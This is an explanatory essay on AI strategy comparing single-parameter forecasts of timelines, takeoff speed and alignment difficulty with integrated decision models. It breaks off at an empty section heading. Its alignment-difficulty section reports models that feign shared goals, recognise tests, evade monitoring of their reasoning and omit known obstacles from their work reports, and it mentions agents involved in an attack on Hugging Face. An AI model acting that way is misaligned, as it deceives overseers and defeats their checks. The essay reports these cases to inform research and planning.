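# Single-parameter forecasts and integrated models in AI strategy

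## What do AI strategists need to know, and what are the two ways of finding out?

AI strategy is research on which goals and actions would make the arrival of very powerful AI go well. Strategists advise governments, AI companies and charitable funders, and much of their advice depends on things nobody yet knows: when such AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and how hard it will be to make it do what its developers intend. They can investigate these unknowns in two ways. One is to make a parameter estimate, which covers a single unknown by itself, such as the year by which AI has an even chance of reaching some level of ability. The other is to build an integrated model, in equations or prose, that combines several unknowns to show what they imply together.

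### A grant for two years or for fifteen

Suppose that in late 2026 a foundation can pay for one of two projects. In one, experienced researchers turn existing safety techniques into detailed plans that AI companies can adopt, which takes two years. In the other, a university group founds a new research field and trains people for it, which takes fifteen years. The better choice depends first on when advanced AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) sets out three scenarios, in which AI systems take over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It is a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The two-year project would finish in late 2028, too late for the first scenario but in time for the other two. The fifteen-year project would finish in late 2041 and could help only in the last.

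Probabilities can be used to work out how much better the slow project has to be. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2038. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. If a project is worth nothing once such AI exists, then on Ord's figures the two-year project keeps more than 90% of its expected value and the fifteen-year project keeps less than half, so the slow one would have to do about twice as much good if completed in time. Ord also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that it arrives before January 2029 and a 24% chance that it arrives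 after January 2037. On those figures, the slow project would have to do at least three times as much good.

Knowing the arrival date would not be enough to make the choice. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, they may surpass humans within months or stay near that level for years. In the slow case, as Forethought points out, a funder could for a while hire as many equally skilled AI researchers as it could afford, all under human control. Money saved for that period might achieve more than either project. In the fast case, the period is too short to use, so safety work has to be ready beforehand.

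The foundation also needs to know how much work safety takes. If modest improvements to today's techniques are enough, the two-year project covers much of the need. If they are not, somebody has to develop alternatives to current alignment methods. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord names such alternatives among the projects that may take many years and still be worth starting. The unknowns also interact. If alignment is hard and AI arrives in 2030, the two-year project does too little and the fifteen-year project finishes too late, so the foundation may do better to fund efforts to slow AI development, a conclusion it would not reach from a forecast of the arrival date alone.

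### Where each parameter starts and stops

A timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and forecasters state very different levels. In a 2023 survey of AI scientists, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked. The report adds that changing the wording within a single definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

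Other groups define the endpoint differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a much narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, cites a February 2026 article in *Nature* which holds that existing frontier systems already count as AGI. The arrival date therefore lies in the past, a few years away or in the next century, depending on the endpoint. Many other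 endpoints are possible, as the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

A planner needs a timeline that ends at the point after which the plan stops working. Ord sets his threshold at civilisation-wide change because it would disrupt most plans that had not yet produced results. But a plan may stop working before that change is visible. In *Poll*, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021) asked an online forum which variables matter most. One answer listed two endpoints for timelines: the first AI capable of changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and the first "AI-induced potential point of no return". If the point of no return comes first, a project that matures between the two dates will be too late, even though it matures before that AI arrives.

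Agreeing on an endpoint would settle only part of the dispute over dates. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from one stated high level of capability to a much higher one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a numerical model of AI progress, defines several levels that can serve as endpoints. They run from the automated coder through the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research and development, including choosing experiments, to superintelligence. A superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who measures from the superhuman researcher will report a faster takeoff than one who measures from the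 automated coder, even if both expect the same course of events.

Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Forecasters could measure it in researcher-years, money, months of delay or lost performance, rather than as a date. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima use the term "alignment tax", which is how much harder it is to create an aligned AI than an unaligned one when powerful AI becomes possible. A low tax gives developers less reason to build an unaligned system. This definition ties the tax to timelines, because it may be high in 2028 but low in 2045 if researchers use the years between well.

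### The other parameters

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, calls all three quantities strategic parameters. In *Advanced AI Governance* he defines these as features of the world that "significantly determine the strategic nature of the advanced AI ...". Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are among his technical parameters. Deployment parameters, such as the geography of the research field and the supply of chips, concern who will build advanced AI and with what. Governance parameters, such as existing laws and people's trust in developers, concern the conditions for intervening. The foundation's grant could easily depend on a deployment parameter. Forethought considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead if automated AI research arrives only in 2045. In that case, a new field whose contacts are all in American companies would have much less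 influence.

Maas sorts the research itself into three orders:

1. Problem-clarifying work tries to understand the parameters of the problem.
2. Option-identifying work asks which actors matter, what levers they hold and how others can influence their use of them.
3. Prescriptive work starts from some view of the problem and the options, compares theories of how the problem could be solved, and sets priorities or drafts policies to match.

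Maas thinks most object-level work in the field has gone into reducing uncertainty about strategic parameters, and that the literature on the problem is better organised than the literature on concrete proposals. This only partly supports the idea that parameter work predominates. Maas estimates that his review captures at best about 70% of the relevant research, since much of it is unpublished. He also places abstract models and wargames in the first order, so problem-clarifying work includes more than forecasts of single parameters.

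The list of candidate parameters is long. On 22 January 2021, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima asked readers of LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk, to propose variables that would help in predicting and influencing how AI goes, suggest ways of measuring them, and vote. They gave five examples: timelines, takeoff speed, the alignment tax, whether one organisation or many would control transformative AI, and whether developers would train all such systems in the same way. The poll drew 28 answers, 23 of them beyond the examples. Some were technical, such as whether AI would deceive its overseers or how far it would depend on unusual hardware. Others concerned society, such as whether the people who matter will believe that AI is a serious danger, whether things will go seriously wrong before they go irreversibly wrong, and whether coordination will be easier or harder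 by then than now.

The organisers ruled out in advance variables such as whether AI systems in the long-term future will be aligned. This is plainly important, they wrote, but not helpful to think about, because it comes close to restating the outcome that strategists want to explain. The answers still overlap a good deal. For example, early accidents would affect public understanding of misalignment, and both would affect how worried decision-makers are. The voters also disagreed about importance. They first marked down the question of whether there would be one controlling organisation or many, which one commenter had thought uncontroversially important, and then voted it back up. The answers come from volunteers on a single forum and cannot be used to rank the variables, but they show the size of the modelling problem. If each of the 28 variables had only two possible values, there would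 be about 268 million combinations, compared with eight for three such variables.

### From one forecast to a ranking of actions

Nobody can model all of those combinations, so every integrated model leaves most of the list out. What remains can still do more or less of the work of a decision. Four steps lead from a lone forecast to a recommendation:

1. a forecast of one parameter;
2. a joint forecast of several parameters;
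3. a model whose output is a probability of catastrophe;
4. a decision model, which ranks actions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on AGI illustrates the first step. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if they do. A forecast like this addresses a clear question whose answer anyone can eventually check. The foundation can use it to estimate the chance that a project matures before the deadline, which is all that the calculations with Ord's and Kokotajlo's figures estimated.

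From a joint forecast, the foundation also learns which outcomes tend to occur together. The AI Futures Project uses one set of equations to model both the arrival of the automated coder and the progress from there to superintelligence. It runs the model many times with different settings, and each run pairs an arrival date with a takeoff. In some runs, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months; in others, progress fizzles out until more computing power arrives. These pairs are useful because, as Forethought argues, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI will arrive late and also improve slowly afterwards. Two separate forecasts would hide this connection. However, a joint forecast needs more inputs, and the AI Futures Project concedes that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

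At the third step the modeller adds a link from circumstances to harm. For each scenario *s* the model needs the probability of the scenario and the probability of catastrophe if it occurs:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(*s*) × P(catastrophe | *s*)

In an invented example, a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, while a slow one has a 70% chance and would bring a 5% risk. The total risk is 6% plus 3.5%, or 9.5%. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the less likely scenario, which neither of the first two steps could have shown. The foundation now knows how large the risk is and which scenario contributes most to it, but it still can't compare its two projects, because neither appears in the formula. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, because someone who knows that an event has a 20% chance still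 knows little about whether a given course of action would change it.

A decision model adds actions and a measure of how good their results are. In Maas's terms, it draws on all three orders of research, whereas the first three steps can use first-order research alone. It also needs inputs that no forecaster can supply. Sarma and colleagues list values, feasible options, political and financial constraints, and attitudes to risk. They observe that two people who accept identical forecasts may therefore decide differently.

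Forethought's note contains most of a small decision model. Its measure for work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Adding the probability of each scenario, which the note deliberately leaves aside, gives a score for any action *a*:

Score(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × risk reduction(*a*, *s*) × value of the future(*s*)

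Two contributors each estimated the last term by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society then avoids serious errors in working out and combining its values. One contributor's estimates were 0.044 for the 2027 scenario, 0.068 for 2035 and 0.043 for 2045.

These numbers affect the grant decision. Suppose that the 2035 and 2045 scenarios are equally likely, and that the two-year project would reduce takeover risk by the same amount in both. The fifteen-year project helps only in the 2045 scenario, so if only timing matters, it must reduce the risk there by twice as much to be equally valuable. If the value of the future is also counted, it must reduce the risk by about 2.6 times as much, because avoiding a takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario.

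The ranking also depends on who acts. Forethought advises experienced people who can start safety work at once to concentrate on short timelines, where it expects talent to be scarcer than money. It advises funders to concentrate on scenarios nearer 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, also warns that a shortage of grantmakers may delay much of the new money by years. It is unclear how much a foundation should rely on a figure like 2.6, because the contributors call several of their inputs illegible guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the short-timelines future come out as most valuable.

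## How well can each parameter be estimated on its own?

The evidence for the three main parameters is very uneven. Timeline forecasters have surveys, forecasting contests, and a measurement of AI ability that goes back to 2019. People who study takeoff speed have a few early figures on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Alignment difficulty has no agreed unit, so nobody can forecast it the way people forecast a date.

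### Timelines

Many timeline forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long those tasks take people. It is often mistaken for how long a system can work unattended. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

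The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the system's time horizon, the curve has the form

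P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length *h* gives a 50% chance of success. If β were 1, a system with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Individual tasks vary more than the curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

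METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that METR's latest update, in November 2026, put the doubling time at 3.6 months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about ten.

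To turn this trend into a timeline, a forecaster has to decide what horizon AI must reach, which the data can't determine. Suppose the best systems now have a horizon of one 40-hour working week. If AI research becomes automatic at a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the trend reaches it in mid-2028 on the faster doubling time and early 2030 on the slower one. If it takes a horizon of 100 working years, the same measurement gives dates of mid-2030 and early 2034.

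The measurement became less reliable during 2026, because the best systems could do nearly all of METR's tasks. The curve gives a good estimate of a horizon only if there are many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those were more often guesses. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. In May, METR warned that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set.

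METR then extended the set with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. They did much worse on tasks whose answers no program could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

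Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for extrapolation because some of the early growth in horizons took little added capability. Outside that range, however, Fithian's curve is close to the straight line that METR assumed, so the finding gives little reason to expect a slowdown at today's lengths. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability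 has units of equal size, and that claims about exponential progress or a plateau depend on the measure chosen.

It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a recent acceleration on three measures but warns that all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train systems on automatically checked answers in these fields, so progress may not have sped up in the same way elsewhere.

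Figures from inside AI companies allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was quick enough that agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of perhaps three hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

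In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares estimates of the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and Naam thinks this gap discredits the extrapolations. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast, so a working week on METR's scale could be half a day for an OpenAI researcher. That would account for most of the difference at 50% success, but not for a factor of 33 at 80%. The longer estimates Naam uses are also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, so some of the error may come from that extrapolation rather than from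 METR's measurements.

Other forecasters ask people for a date directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then, which together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has a long-running question on general AI that uses different tests, including assembling a model car from instructions. Slow progress in robotics would delay the Metaculus milestone but not the institute's, which excludes mainly physical work, so their dates could differ even if the forecasters agree.

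### Takeoff speed

Before a takeoff begins, the nearest available evidence about it is how much AI already speeds up AI research, since most accounts of a fast takeoff involve AI systems that help build better ones.

The most detailed study so far is METR's, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the company gave them data on training and computing power, the results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

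A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and estimates very tentatively that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI. METR also says its figure may be too high, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

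Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute because Anthropic, which had the right to censor confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore trust its judgement more than they should have to.

Staff impressions are a poor substitute. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly argued, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's staff survey was too small, too coarse and too dependent on its wording to reveal much about the risk from automated research. METR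 also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up short of full automation, which METR reported finding in November.

AI's uneven performance across research tasks may explain why individual and company-wide speed can differ so much. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers need all of this work done, the parts that AI does badly will delay the rest. Researchers still clearly value the agents. When OpenAI asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30%.

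Takeoff speed can't be determined from today's acceleration alone, even if that is measured exactly, because it also depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than rising difficulty slows it down. Suppose that two levels of capability are five years apart at the old pace of progress, and that research now runs at twice that pace. If the pace stays the same, closing the gap takes two and a half years. If the pace doubles again each time AI advances by what used to be a year's progress, closing the gap takes just under one year (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32). If each further improvement is harder to find, the pace may fall back.

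The evidence on that question is thin. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it said it had no confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, among other material. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that obstacles may appear. That extrapolation assumes that the feedback stays strong, which the published evidence cannot confirm.

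### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty has no measure equivalent to METR's hours, and people usually describe it in a few broad cases. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, discusses Anthropic's division into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. In the optimistic case, better techniques will help developers train beneficial systems. In the pessimistic case, the techniques fail, and their failure becomes a key sign that the problem cannot be solved. The three cases help Anthropic think about the purpose of its research, but they have no probabilities attached, and there is no measurement to determine which case is true.

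Sammy Martin, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed a finer scale of ten levels, ordered by the kind of technique that would be enough to align AI. At the easy end, today's methods keep working up to superintelligence, and systems never start seeking power by accident. At the hard end, any superhuman system built with deep learning develops dangerous goals whatever its developers do. Around levels 5 and 6, which are moderately difficult, systems may start pretending to share their developers' goals because it helps them get what they want.

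The scale makes disagreements easier to state. Someone who expects level 3 and someone who expects level 8 can see that they differ over whether current methods will keep working. But the scale only ranks the levels. The step from 2 to 3 may not take as much research as the step from 7 to 8, so a planner cannot average the levels or convert them into years. Even if a foundation knew the answer was level 6, it would not know whether its two-year project was enough.

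Evidence about the level of alignment difficulty is also hard to interpret. If a system behaves well in every test, alignment may be easy, or it may be moderately difficult and the system may have recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. Good results are therefore weak evidence unless testers can rule out the second explanation, which is becoming harder with recent systems.

Developers' safety reports on new models illustrate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's report on two successors to GPT-6 Astra. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that developers are losing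 ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading with each generation. The similar scores could also mean that OpenAI's methods kept up with a more capable model, and we can't tell from the scores alone which interpretation is right.

Such ratings concern the risk from a particular model, with particular safeguards, in the uses its developer has in mind. A low rating may mean that the model has good goals, that it is not yet capable of serious harm, or that it is closely monitored. A company could honestly rate each of its models as low risk for years without learning how hard it will be to align much more capable ones.

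The only figures in natural units, such as working weeks, measure effort. OpenAI reports that the documented working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. Part of the rise came after its agents were involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July. A planner could easily compare the work done with the work the problem requires if both could be estimated in working weeks, but no one knows how much the problem requires.

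### How past forecasts turned out

A common way to score a forecast on a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and someone who gives it 30% scores 0.49. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to score lower than that to show any skill. Similar scoring rules exist for questions about dates and quantities.

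By such standards the early record on AI is poor. Convergence Analysis quotes a later assessment of Metaculus's 2019 tournament, Forecasting AI Progress, which found that its forecasts narrowly beat chance and did worse than usual for the site's questions about quantities. Mühlbacher and Scoblic examined a different set of Metaculus questions on AI and thought the forecasts had beaten chance by more than a narrow margin. But they agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than others, and Metaculus has a worse record on AI than on its other subjects. These results are better evidence about the state of forecasting at that time than about the people who enter forecasts now.

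More recent forecasts have often been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when METR's longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. By 5 March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she considered her forecast much too conservative. The horizon of a working week that METR reported in November is close to her upper figure, but it comes from a different set of tasks and is hard to score exactly. Forecasts of AI's effect on research were also too low. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

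How a forecast compares with reality can depend on the quantity measured. Mowshowitz thinks a doubled pace of research puts the world several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam compares the same scenario with the length of tasks AI can do inside OpenAI and Google, and finds its figures more than a hundred times too high. Both may be right if AI speeds up research a good deal but fails at most long tasks. A forecast that names a precise quantity lets people discover such differences, whereas a vaguer one would let each side claim success.

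Scoring forecasts also helps little with the outcomes that strategists care about most. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, and rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of debate, the experts still gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' record on ordinary questions did not persuade the experts, and there is no past AI transition from which either group could take a base rate.

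### What is gained and lost by estimating parameters separately

A forecaster who works on one parameter can revise an estimate quickly, as Cotra did within two months, without rebuilding a model of everything else. Specialists can also divide the work. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so a statistician can test whether a different curve fits better without recruiting engineers or timing them on hundreds of tasks. Someone who knows nothing about alignment can still improve the measurement of time horizons, and planners can use the result whatever their view of alignment.

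The quantity may change while people are forecasting it. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 systems it had already measured, partly because some of the others were no longer available. It corrected a statistical mistake in March and added new kinds of task in November. Each change improved the measure, and the January recalculation mostly left the estimates within their earlier margins of error. But METR may replace the tasks that defined "the METR horizon" when a prediction was made before that prediction can be checked.

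Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a large survey of AI experts that Convergence Analysis cites, Katja Grace and her colleagues found wording effects so strong that they warned readers against treating even the combined answer to a question as an accurate guide. Adding respondents doesn't fix this, because a thousand people who react to the wording in the same way will produce a narrow range of answers around the wrong value.

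Estimating parameters separately also tends to draw effort toward whatever is easiest to measure. METR could build its first task sets quickly because software either passes a test or fails it, and developers train their systems on this kind of task for the same reason. Progress on these tasks became fast and well documented. METR did not publish results on designing evaluations and judging arguments until late 2026, although an AI that takes over research will need both skills. Alignment difficulty may matter as much to the foundation's choice as the arrival date, but there is still no series of measurements to extrapolate from.

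## When does a better estimate change a decision?

People who pay for forecasts usually have a choice to make, and a more accurate forecast helps them only if it could change that choice. Whether it could do so depends on their other beliefs as well as on the forecast.

### Two actions and two unknowns

In an invented example, a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives early and a 50% chance that alignment is hard. The planner can take only one of two actions. Action A is a crash programme of alignment research, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if AI arrives early and alignment is hard, but doesn't change it otherwise. Action B is better security at AI companies, which lowers the risk by 3 points in every case.

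The two 50% estimates do not determine which action is better, because A helps only when both conditions hold, and the probability of that also depends on how the conditions are related. If they are independent, both hold with probability 25%, so A removes 2.5 points on average and B is better. But early arrival may make hard alignment more likely, since researchers would have had less time to find methods that work. A is better if the probability that both conditions hold is above 30%. At 40%, for example, it removes 4 points on average.

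A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. These are the joint distributions for the three cases:

| | Independent | Tie | Strongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, hard alignment | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Early arrival, easier alignment | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Late arrival, hard alignment | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Late arrival, easier alignment | 25% | 30% | 40% |
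| Average risk removed by A | 2.5 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Average risk removed by B | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |

In every column, the two rows with early arrival add up to 50%, and so do the two rows with hard alignment. If one panel of experts forecast the arrival date and another estimated how hard alignment is, both could be exactly right and the planner still wouldn't know which action to take.

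To fill this gap, the planner only needs to estimate how likely alignment is to be hard if AI arrives early, which doesn't require a large model. A is better if that probability is above 60%, and B is better if it is below.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the planner resolves an uncertainty before making it. If U(*a*) is the risk that action *a* removes, the value of learning an answer is

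E[ max U(*a* | answer) ] − max E[ U(*a*) ]

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action after learning the answer, and the second is the result of choosing the best action now.

In the independent case, the planner would choose B without further information and remove 3 points. Suppose the planner could first learn whether AI will arrive early or late, each of which has a 50% chance. If it will arrive early, the planner would switch to A, which would remove 5 points on average because alignment still has a 50% chance of being hard. If it will arrive late, the planner would stay with B and remove 3 points. The average of 5 and 3 is 4, so learning the timing is worth 1 point. By the same arithmetic, learning whether alignment is hard is also worth 1 point.

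Learning both is worth 1.75 points. The planner would choose A in the 25% of cases where it removes 10 points and B in the rest, for an average of 4.75. The total is less than 2 because the second answer is useless half the time, since a planner who knows that AI will arrive late will choose B however hard alignment is. The second answer adds less when the parameters are strongly linked. If both conditions hold with probability 40%, learning the arrival date is worth 1.5 points, and then learning how hard alignment is adds only 0.3.

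Research more often shifts a probability than reveals the answer. In the independent case, A overtakes B once the chance of early arrival exceeds 60%. A study that would move the planner from 50% to either 40% or 60% therefore has no value for this decision, even though it improves the forecast. One that would move the planner to 30% or 70%, with equal chances, is worth a quarter of a point. The same method can show whether it is worth studying how the parameters are linked. If the planner thinks the independent and strongly linked cases are equally plausible, A is the better choice, at 3.25 points, and learning which case is true is worth another quarter of a point.

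An estimate matters only if some result the planner might plausibly get would change the choice. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tested how often this happens for a funder of work on AI risk. The funder must decide how much to spend each year, but is unsure whether to believe a model with a median AGI arrival date of 2027 or one with a median of 2039. Cook measured success by the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later years. There was little or no gain when the funder's confidence in the 2027 model changed by less than 10 percentage points, and even a move between 40% and 60% made very little difference.

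A spending plan can change by small amounts, so unlike the choice between A and B, it shifts a little with every change in belief. But a plan close to the best one does almost as well, so small errors do much less harm than large ones. In Cook's examples, a funder who went from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other, and changed the plan to match, gained between 18% and 45% on the measure of success. Cook's summary and analysis seem inconsistent about which error is worse. In the summary, a funder who discovers that timelines are short gains more, but in the analysis, people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. All of these figures depend on Cook's guesses about how much spending improves the odds.

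### Probability times leverage

AI strategists disagree about whether to plan mainly for early arrival, and much of the argument is about scenarios that are unlikely but where effort would achieve a lot. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario turns out to be the real one. A planner can set priorities by multiplying it by the scenario's probability:

Priority(*s*) = P(*s*) × leverage(*s*)

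If early arrival has a 20% chance, and a year's work would do five times as much good in that scenario as in a late one, multiplying probability by relative benefit gives the early scenario a weight of 1 and the late one 0.8. More of the effort should then go to the early scenario, even though it is less likely.

People who favour planning for early arrival usually say that few others are preparing for it and that the risk of AI takeover would be higher. Forethought, in its note of January 2026, accepts both points but argues that they leave out too much. The note's two contributors, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, first separate two kinds of work. Takeover work raises *p*, the probability of avoiding an AI takeover. Trajectory work, such as preventing coups that use AI, raises *V*, the value of the future if no takeover happens. If a future lost to takeover counts as zero,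 the expected value of the future is *p* × *V*, and the two kinds of work are worth

takeover work: Δ*p* × *V*
trajectory work: *p* × Δ*V*

Work to prevent an AI takeover and work to prevent a handful of people from seizing power each make the other more valuable, because preventing one outcome achieves less if the other happens anyway.

The contributors next ask how Δ*p* for takeover work varies with the arrival date. Later arrival gives people more time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, a movement for doing as much good as possible, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow to between two and six times their present size. But governments and other funders would also have more time to act, so each extra contribution might achieve less, and there would probably be less risk left to remove. The balance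 of these effects is different for funders than for experienced people who can start at once, so Forethought advises the two groups differently.

### How the appendix values each future

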